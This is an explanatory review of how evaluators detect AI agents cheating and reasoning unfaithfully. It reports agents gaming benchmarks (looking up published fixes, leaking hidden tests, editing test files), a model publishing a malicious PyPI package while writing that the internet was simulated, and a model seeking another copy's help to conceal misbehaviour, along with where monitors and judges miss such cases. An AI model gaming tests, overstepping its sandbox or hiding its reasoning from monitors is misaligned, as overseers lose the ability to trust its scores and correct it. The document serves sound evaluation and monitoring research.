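If a model could do only trivial work without writing, an evaluator who could read everything it wrote would not need to worry much about unwritten reasoning. *Think Fast*, a 2026 paper, measures how much models can do without writing. It gives them tasks they must answer immediately, without written reasoning, and compares their success with how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

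The paper estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, ran the same tests on a newer OpenAI model and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) If that estimate is right, the forecast for 2028 came true more than a year early. UK AISI separately estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems, according to the follow-up.

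The new figure depends heavily on an assumption. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where its success rate drops. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave a horizon of 150 minutes. The follow-up added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which the model scored close to the maximum gave 9 minutes instead.

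Other estimates in the follow-up are lower still. The median across the 16 benchmarks that individually produced a usable estimate was 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median understates the improvement because it excludes the tests on which GPT-6 Astra did best. The limit also varies greatly with the type of task, from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to more than 2 hours for spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. For an 80% success rate, GPT-6 Astra's limit was only about a minute and a half, even with the hypothetical benchmarks included.

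Ordinary text can also give a model more room for reasoning it doesn't write down. In one experiment, the follow-up added counting numbers after the question, though they contained no information about the problem. With 500 numbers, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%, presumably because the model used the extra text as processing time. The effect was not general, since the added numbers lowered its score on a test of strategic scheming. The long tool outputs that fill an agent's history might also provide extra processing time, but the experiment did not test that.

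These horizons apply to a single answer, but an agent may take thousands of steps. It can do a little unwritten work at each one, and its commands and files carry the results forward. A complicated plan would probably still leave traces in what the agent writes or does, but most cheating doesn't require one. A person needs only seconds to decide to open a file of answers, which is well within even GPT-5.5's horizon. Opus 4.7's silence in UK AISI's tests is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about whether the model was trying to hide anything.

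### Written reasoning that does not explain the action

Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The usual test is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions using it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a hint that the answer to a problem was 4. Its working looked normal, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The paper also describes models that made a mistake in their written steps but still gave the right answer, so they must have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

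Models in tests of this kind often don't mention that they used a hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and others with six types of hint, in which models disclosed using the hint in well under 20% of cases. In an agent evaluation, the hint might be an answer key left in the sandbox. The agent could read it, then write a page of plausible working that ends at the right answer. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would credit the agent with solving the problem.

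*Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that gives a wrong cause for a decision from reasoning that leaves out an important part of it. A reviewer can sometimes catch a wrong cause by looking for contradictions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with an argument each time. An omission is harder to catch because everything in the text may be true. The paper's method is to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Anthropic used the same idea to reconsider what one of its models had written during a real break-in.

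### What Mythos 5 wrote about the simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic published a report on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic said the model appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. It based this on the model's reasoning, in which the model regularly called the internet simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

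At action 81, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

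Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulation, but weaker evidence of bias. The model in the run had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and the copies had not, so some of the gap could come from trusting the prompt.

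Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the transcript. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. This rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It rose back to about 40% after the scaffold compacted the history for the second time. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described them as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

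These answers contradict one another, so at least some are not accurate reports of a settled belief. Evaluators can't tell from the answers alone which ones are accurate. Anthropic found that small changes in a question's wording changed the answers, and a question mid-task may itself prompt the model to consider something it had not.

Resampling is better suited to showing what drove the actions. Anthropic went back to a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence in front of the model, and ran it forward again many times. When resampled from just before it committed to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs. Adding signs that the internet was real raised that share to about 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, whatever the evidence.

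However, when Anthropic made a further edit stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore took account of whether its target was real, but it seems to have stopped only once it was certain of this. That fits Anthropic's description of the behaviour as reckless better than the idea that the model secretly knew the truth throughout.

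The model's recent activity also affected whether it stopped. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that recent activity also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

The resampling results are Anthropic's strongest evidence on this point because they compare what the same model does in nearly identical situations. Their limits are that a Claude model simulated the tool outputs in the longer replays, language models did the grading, and every replay started after the agent had already left its intended environment.

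Finally, Anthropic examined the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it produces text. One tool, which translates activations into a paragraph of plain English, gave a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

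This is the weakest evidence of the four. The translation tool's output can include fabrications, and the 19% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a run that really was simulated. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of unstated doubts. It also found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The tests support the narrower conclusion that what Mythos 5 wrote about the simulation was a poor predictor of what it would do. A monitor that read the reasoning along with the actions would have missed the case.

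Written reasoning can have more effect on what other models do. Anthropic ran similar tests on the internal research model that stopped attacking a company when it recognised it as real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off every time when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the environment was real, and never when the sentence stated that the environment was simulated. Because results for one model do not carry over to another, evaluators may have to run this kind of test on each model to learn how far to trust its reasoning.

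### What access to reasoning adds

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful evidence. If an agent writes that it is about to copy the published fix, a reviewer learns something important, even if the agent says nothing the next time. The benefit can be large, as METR's result with GPT-5 shows. When GPT-6 Astra was tested as a monitor for sabotage, it caught 54% of cases from the agent's actions alone and 99% when it also had the agent's reasoning, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

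OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly found that monitors which see only actions and outputs do far worse than those that read the reasoning. It also found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) helps to explain why. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, what it wrote almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A model can more easily leave a clue unmentioned when it can use the clue without working through it in writing.

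This gives evaluators some protection against elaborate cheating, which should require more writing than opening an answer file. The protection shrinks as models become able to do more without writing. METR's 2025 finding needs to be repeated on newer models, because the ones METR tested probably had much shorter horizons than GPT-6 Astra.

The value of the reasoning also depends on how the company trained the model. If a company penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model could learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. Either would reduce the penalties and make later transcripts look cleaner. For this reason, some companies avoid training on what the reasoning contains.

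OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for its evaluation. METR found cheating so often that its estimate of the model's ability changed enormously depending on how it counted those runs. Even so, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because if OpenAI and METR could detect these faults, they would probably have detected more serious ones too. METR credited this detection partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, its monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents.

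By the same logic, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It had grounds for this concern, since GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Leaving the reasoning alone during training is not a complete safeguard. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Chen and others found that models exploited flaws in their training tasks without mentioning it, even without being trained against a monitor. Training that rewarded only correct results made their reasoning more faithful at first, but this soon levelled off.

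An outside evaluator can't tell from a transcript which kind of training produced it. Reasoning that never mentions cheating may look the same whether the model doesn't cheat or has learned not to write about it. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

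## Searching transcripts, and how undetected events change a score

An evaluator who has the raw reasoning, the tool calls and the network log still has to find the few relevant lines. Many of the 6,390 transcripts in UK AISI's study of hacking exercises ran to more than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading full-time would need about two years to finish them. Evaluators therefore give most of the reading to language models. These reviews have caught cheating that inflated scores and faults that masked ability, but any cheating or fault they miss still affects the score.

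### How a review works

The evaluator first decides which runs to search and what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues advise settling the purpose of the search early, because it determines which errors matter. Someone looking for deleted databases can check every alarm by hand, so the search should miss as few cases as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. Someone estimating how much a behaviour affects the pass rate has to control both missed cases and false alarms.

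Evaluators usually read a few transcripts by hand next, to learn what to search for. UK AISI began with failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that some models refused outright, while others tried for a while and then gave up. It then used simple counts and keyword searches to look for the same patterns across the whole set.

The length of the transcripts alone exposed one serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered this text into the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

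Finding behaviour that has no telltale phrase requires a judge, a language model that checks each transcript against a rubric, which is a written procedure for deciding whether the behaviour occurred. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a rubric with a category for each known way to cheat on a benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for unexpected cases. For the date library, one category might be looking up the published fix, which would include opening the project's newest release but not installing the missing package.

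CAISI gives each transcript to three different models, along with the score and the intended solution. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to them. The tool averages the three confidences, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the tool was developed. The first judges flagged too much, including any internet search, so CAISI narrowed the rubric as people checked the results. The judges also had trouble determining from a transcript whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI began giving them that information. They became much more reliable on hacking exercises once they could compare the agent's approach with the intended one.

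Some false alarms came from the task's rules. One prompt banned agents from looking up "any additional information" about a security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The judges raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote its prompts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* notes that several of these lessons went into a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators, which sets out the steps for building and testing such tools.

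The last step is to compare the judge's labels with those of human readers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a balanced sample of flagged and unflagged runs, preferably ones that nobody used to write the rubric. In practice, people often check only the flagged runs. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a study of agents that improve other models, a GPT-6 auditor searched the runs and human experts rechecked every case of cheating it identified. This removes false alarms but doesn't measure how much cheating the auditor missed.

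In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) checked samples of flagged runs on three benchmarks and found that the judge was right in 87%, 94% and 100% of them. These percentages measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, so a judge that flagged one obvious case and missed 50 others would have a precision of 100%. The researchers say they did not measure the judge's misses because confirming that a long transcript contains no violation takes far more work than confirming a violation the judge has flagged.

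### What reviews have found

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search through its own past evaluations. The rates cover runs that passed because the agent cheated:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
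| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed every case but the tool may have missed others. The averages also hide large differences between models. CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks (1% of its runs) by getting around the tests, and found no such cases for the other models. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same few loopholes, so the 4.8% largely reflects those particular tasks.

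Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench exercise, and no guess succeeded. Some agents edited SWE-bench's test files, which had no effect because the harness restores them before grading. These attempts didn't inflate any score, but they would have under a weaker grader.

The low rates from 2025 are a poor guide to newer agents. CAISI's tool found only two cases of an agent solving a SWE-bench task by looking up newer code, both involving o3. Jain's reviewer found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix online in 57% of its SWE-Bench Pro transcripts. The benchmarks and review methods differ, but those differences can hardly explain the whole gap. Definitions of cheating also vary. CAISI counts a run as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, even if the prompt didn't prohibit what the agent did,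 while UK AISI's much higher rates include failed attempts.

Reviewers also find faults unrelated to the agent's conduct. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool for searching transcripts with language models, on 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. One was TAU-bench Airline, the customer-service test, whose official code included a scaffold that gives the model worked examples before each task. They found that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself, so they discarded all the results from their runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

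An agent in those runs could have done nothing wrong and still received an inflated score, because the leak was in its prompt. A judge that read only the agent's actions would have seen ordinary customer service. This is a practical reason to show judges the agent's full inputs as well.

The same review suggested that some low scores understated what the agents could do. On CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing research, agents met an obstacle in their environment, such as software that would not install, in 40% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. The gap was far larger on AssistantBench, a web-research test, at 56% and 2%, but the rubric there flagged runs that ended without a final answer, which would nearly always be failures. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that an agent might have failed later even without the obstacle.

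### Half the tasks in a customer-service test

Kirgis and colleagues examined runs from 13 models on TAU-bench Airline to find out whether low scores reflected weak agents or faulty tasks. They started with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, a sign that something other than skill was deciding the result. Two language-model judges then read the failed runs together with the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

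They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's written policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, including a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

The benchmark's usual score is the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. The models averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. These figures imply that the models passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts, so nearly all of those tasks counted as failures.

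A search that starts with the hardest tasks could inflate the score by throwing out tasks that are difficult but fair. The manual check guards against this, and so does an independent review by researchers at Amazon, who flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so the exact size of the increase depends on whose list one uses.

Removing the faulty tasks did not make the score a good guide to safety. Kirgis and colleagues examined what happened in 13 of the sound tasks when the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

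### Runs left out and events not recognised

A review can miss an event because it left out the run or because it did not recognise what happened in it. If a review covers 90% of the runs in which agents cheated and detects 80% of the cheating in those runs, it finds 72% of the total (0.9 × 0.8), and a better judge can raise only the 80%.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins, in July 2026, covered 141,006 runs but not the one with the January break-in, so even a perfect review of those runs would have missed it.

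The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, did not rely on Anthropic's beliefs about which environments had internet access. It included training runs, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

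Finding the four known cases again is a sensible test of the search, but four cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity well. A method that catches 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time. The four were also conspicuous, with agents spending hours on real websites, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The search would probably be less sensitive to a single brief visit. Its first stage also depends on the transcript containing an address. If a provider-side tool contacted the website and returned only a finished answer, the transcript might contain no address for the filter to find.

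HAL's review had a similar gap in coverage. Kapoor and colleagues searched only the runs of scaffolds written for specific benchmarks, so they left out Generalist, whose ungraded airline runs Liu later found. A transcript judge might not have detected the missing grades even if the review had included those runs.

Anthropic also tested whether a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have recognised the incidents. In the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, so Anthropic does not expect that it would have caught the incident. The monitor classified the actions as allowed because the model claimed that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

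Reading a model's reasoning sometimes helps a monitor. In the run where the internal research model stopped its attack, Anthropic thinks the monitor would have caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. The commands and their results did not trigger the monitor. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for judges that look for cheating, removing the reasoning improved a small judge but helped neither of the larger commercial ones. An evaluator can run the judge with and without the reasoning and have someone read whatever either version flags, at roughly twice the cost.

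### Can language models check language models?

Critics of this approach argue that it moves the problem without solving it. If evaluators need a language model to read the transcript before they can trust a score, then somebody has to evaluate that model too, and so on without end. Reading million-token transcripts several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more runs.

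Kirgis and colleagues reply that the judge's task is much easier than the agent's, because the judge only has to find one behaviour in a fixed text, while the agent has to act sensibly over thousands of steps. They also argue that an evaluator learns more from reading a small set of transcripts closely than from additional runs. This is convincing for faults like the ones in TAU-bench, since more runs of a faulty task would only have made the wrong score more precise.

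GPT-5 flagged 92% of the tasks found faulty in the manual check, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 96%. However, 12 of the 35 tasks GPT-5 flagged were sound. The judges were useful for directing people to tasks worth checking, but an evaluator who deleted every task GPT-5 flagged would have lost almost half of the sound ones.

Judges are also less accurate on long agent transcripts. In *RH-Detect*, two judges were more than 93% accurate overall, but the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use than on the benchmark's other open-ended material. Sensitivity measured on short examples will therefore tend to overstate a judge's sensitivity on agent transcripts.

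Using several judges reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decide whether agents had taken them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 deliberately difficult cases that humans also labeled, each judge matched the human label in 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but both were wrong on 5 of the 23. The error rate should be lower on ordinary runs, but agreement between judges is not a substitute for a human check.

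Better monitoring models should help. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure, which is difficult because a struggling agent also tries odd things. But agents are improving too, so a monitor's past record may not hold for the next agent.

People can end the regress by checking the judge themselves, provided they measure the cheating it misses as well as the runs it wrongly flags. They can read a random sample of the unflagged runs, though this is slow when cheating is rare. They can also test the judge on known cases, including tasks that nobody can pass honestly. CAISI mentions that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built such impossible versions of common benchmarks. Any pass on them must be a cheat, so the share of passes that a judge flags directly measures its sensitivity. That share applies to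 the kinds of cheating that the impossible tasks provoke, and may overstate the judge's sensitivity to methods that nobody has thought of.

### What missed cheating does to a score

Suppose an agent makes 200 runs and passes 120 of them, 30 by cheating. The raw pass rate is 60%. The evaluator reviews all the passes with a judge whose sensitivity is 70%, has people remove any false alarms, and counts the confirmed cheats as failures. The judge finds 21 of the 30 cheats, which leaves 99 passes and a corrected rate of 49.5%. Counting all 30 as failures would give the true rate, 45%.

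The review has removed most of the inflation, but 4.5 percentage points remain. The remainder is (1 − s) × c, or 0.3 × 0.15 here, where s is the review's sensitivity and c is the share of all runs that passed by cheating. Reporting 49.5% as the corrected score without giving the sensitivity may lead readers to treat it as the true rate.

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity can estimate the pass rate more accurately. Dividing the 21 confirmed cases by 0.7 gives 30, which lowers the estimated pass rate to 45%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the nine missed runs. The sensitivity is also an estimate. If it came from a test in which the judge caught 14 of 20 known cheats, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which would put the corrected pass rate between about 38% and 48%.

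Without a human check, false alarms matter as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, first published in 1978, that can be written as

true share = (p − f) / (s − f)

where p is the share of runs the judge flags and f is the share of honest runs it flags by mistake. If f is 10% in the example, the judge flags 9 of the 90 honest passes along with 21 of the 30 cheats. It flags 30 of the 120 passes in total, so p is 25%, and the formula also gives 25%. Failing every flagged run would produce the right score of 45% by luck, because nine honest passes would have taken the place of nine missed cheats.

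The judge's false alarms and misses no longer cancel out when cheating is rare. With only 10 cheats among the 120 passes, the same judge would flag 7 of them and 11 honest runs, so the evaluator would report 18 cheats, almost twice the real number. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that false alarms are also the main source of error for rare violations in harmful online content. The formula can correct for false alarms if the evaluator knows both error rates.

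The correction also needs a reasonably good judge because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge flags 20% of cheats and 10% of honest runs, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in p moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

Differences in the judge's sensitivity can also distort a comparison between two agents. Suppose both have the record in the example, but only the first writes openly about its shortcuts. The judge might catch 90% of the first agent's cheats and 50% of the second's. Their corrected scores would then be 46.5% and 52.5%, making the second agent appear 6 points better. An evaluator who ranks agents on corrected scores needs to estimate the judge's sensitivity separately for each one.

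Evaluators can count a confirmed cheat as a failure or discard the run. CAISI suggests that they can discard such runs when they are rare and fail them automatically when they are common. *RSI-Master* discards the scores of experiments in which agents cheated but includes those experiments in the total when it calculates how often agents cheat. In the example, if a perfect review discarded the 30 cheats, 90 of the remaining 170 runs would be passes, or 53%, compared with 45% if it failed them. Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done about as well on them as on the others, while failing them assumes that it would have solved none of them honestly. The second assumption is too harsh if the agent could have done the work, as Opus 4.7 could on the Ansible bug.

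### When a review finds nothing

Many reviews find no cheating. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two models, is a typical case. The models' developers found that agents could cheat on all four agent benchmarks they used, and they removed the leaked project histories from the benchmarks that had them. They then ran a judge on all their evaluation runs, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant cheating.

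How much such a result rules out depends on the number of transcripts and the judge's sensitivity. If a share p of runs contains cheating, each transcript has a chance of p × s of producing a detection. The chance of no detections in n independent transcripts is (1 − p × s)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nps) when p is small. This falls to 5% when n × p × s is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the rate of cheating is below roughly

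3 / (n × s)

With 200 clean transcripts, the upper limit is about 2.1% if sensitivity is 70% and 7.5% if it is 20%. The figures from Mohl and colleagues fit the same rule, since 75 transcripts and a sensitivity of 80% give a limit of 5%.

A sensitivity of 20% is realistic for some judges. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked conversations in which agents handled transactions for real customers. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found, and in one set of conversations it reported none. The paper argues that a judge's reported rate of zero cannot put an upper bound on the true rate without independent data from human readers. This agrees with the formula, which an evaluator cannot use without measuring s.

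The sensitivity must also apply to the behaviour in question. The Laguna developers built their judge to detect two strategies, copying from the project's history and searching the web for solutions. A limit calculated from its sensitivity to those two would not apply to other behaviour, such as rewriting the tests.

The formula gives no upper limit for events that the harness did not record. If the date library's installer downloads the published fix and the log contains only the installation command, the transcript looks the same as that of an honest run. A judge's sensitivity to the download is then zero, and the formula requires dividing by it. Collecting more clean transcripts does not help, because they all lack the same evidence.

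Usually only some cheating leaves a trace in the transcripts. If a judge catches 70% of the cheating that appears there, but half of all cheating goes unrecorded, its real sensitivity is 35%. Testing the judge on known cases will not reveal this gap, because those cases all left a trace.

*BenchShield* (2026) tested a model's ability to detect cheating from 40 transcripts, without records from the host machine or information about what had reached the grader. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its accuracy was 36%, worse than chance. Judges in *RH-Detect* do far better, so the deciding evidence in these 40 cases probably lay outside the transcript. In such cases, reading the transcript more carefully would help little, and the evaluator needs a different record.

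### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR again measured the 50% time horizon, but on tasks that an agent works through in many steps instead of questions with a single answer. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models usually pass most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

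METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
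|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is beyond the tasks' reliable range |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the model could complete projects that take a person almost seven working weeks.

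The estimates differ so much because only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If the cheating runs count as successes, the model passes so many of these tasks that the curve does not reach 50% within the range of the test, so the estimate is an extrapolation. A handful of runs can therefore change a time horizon by a factor of ten. The pass rate in the invented example moved only from 60% to 45%, because each run has the same small weight in an ordinary pass rate.

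METR said that it did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The usual method gives the narrowest interval, but that interval does not account for two possible errors. The estimate is too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheats still count as passes.

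METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The three estimates therefore depend partly on METR's instructions, and different prompts might have produced fewer disputed cases.

METR still assessed the model's risk, concluding that its abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the best existing models and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores have the same problem unless OpenAI found the cheating in its own runs or the model had less opportunity to cheat on those tests.

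## Logging designs that show whether the record is complete

No judge could have found any cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that METR's harness did not record. An evaluator needs a second log, from a recorder in a different place, to find out how much the first log is missing.

The five natural places for a recorder are the interface to the model, the harness, the operating system, the boundary where traffic leaves the sandbox, and the grader.

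### One command that makes 40 web requests

Suppose the sandbox for the date library has internet access, and the project includes a script that refreshes its reference data. The agent runs the script with one shell command. The script fetches 40 pages, saves them to a folder and prints "References updated". Thirty-nine are calendar tables, and the other is the leap-year file from the library's newest release, which contains the published fix. The agent later opens that file, then changes four lines and passes all twelve hidden tests.

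| Recorder | What its log holds | What its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The model's request to run the script, and the one line it got back | Everything the script did |
| Harness | The command, its result code, its output, and its start and end times | The 40 requests and the saved files |
| Operating system | The processes, 40 outgoing connections and 40 new files | The model's reason for running the script, and usually the page addresses |
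| Network boundary | 40 connections, with the time, site and amount of data for each | The process and the tool call that caused them |
| Grader | Twelve passed tests | How the agent arrived at the code |

An evaluator with only the transcript would see a routine command, followed by the agent reading a file in the project. The transcript would not show that the agent had broken the ban on looking up the fix.

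### The model interface and the harness

The log at the model interface is the best evidence of what information the model had. In this run, the log records that the model received a single line from the script, so it may have had no indication that the script had fetched the fix until the model opened the file.

Inspect's transcript includes the tool call and the sandbox entry for the command. Inspect also writes a separate trace log, which UK AISI designed for diagnosing evaluations that hang. According to UK AISI's *Tracing*, this log marks the start and end of each action, including model calls, tool calls, sandbox commands and writes to remote log storage. An action with a start but no end is a sign that part of the record may be missing, and one command lists all such actions.

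The trace log can also list web requests, but only those made by Inspect's own software, such as calls to the model provider. The script is a separate program inside the sandbox, so its 40 requests would not be listed. An evaluator who saw only calls to the model provider might wrongly conclude that the agent had never gone online.

Inspect keeps trace logs for only the last ten evaluations. An evaluator who starts one evaluation a day would lose each trace within two weeks, whereas Anthropic found its January break-in more than six months after it happened. Evaluators therefore need to copy the traces to permanent storage. They can also add their own entries, for example to log every query a custom search tool sends.

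### The operating system

Every new process, opened file and network connection goes through the operating system, so a recorder there can log a script's actions even if the script prints nothing. *AgentSight*, a 2025 paper by Zheng and others, does this on Linux with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model where they are unencrypted, records kernel events such as new processes, and links the two streams. A second language model helps interpret the result.

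AgentSight works from outside the agent's code, so it needs no changes to the scaffold. In its case studies, it detected reasoning loops that wasted resources and hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent read. These cases show that linking the two streams can explain an incident, but they don't measure what share of all events the tracer records, which an evaluator would need to know to rely on it.

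The type of sandbox determines where such a tracer can run. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so the tracer can run on the host, where the agent cannot reach it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tracer on the host records little of what individual programs inside the virtual machine do. The evaluator has to put the tracer inside the virtual machine instead, where an agent with administrator rights could interfere with it. UK AISI ran its cyber-range agents in virtual machines, so a similar test would also need a recorder outside the virtual machines.

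### The network boundary and the grader

A recorder at the network boundary is usually a proxy or firewall that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. It is outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot edit its log. It logs connections from forgotten background processes as well as those from tool calls.

The log needs to include connections to shared services as well as to outside sites. A recorder that logged only traffic to the public internet would have missed the message board in OpenAI's package cache.

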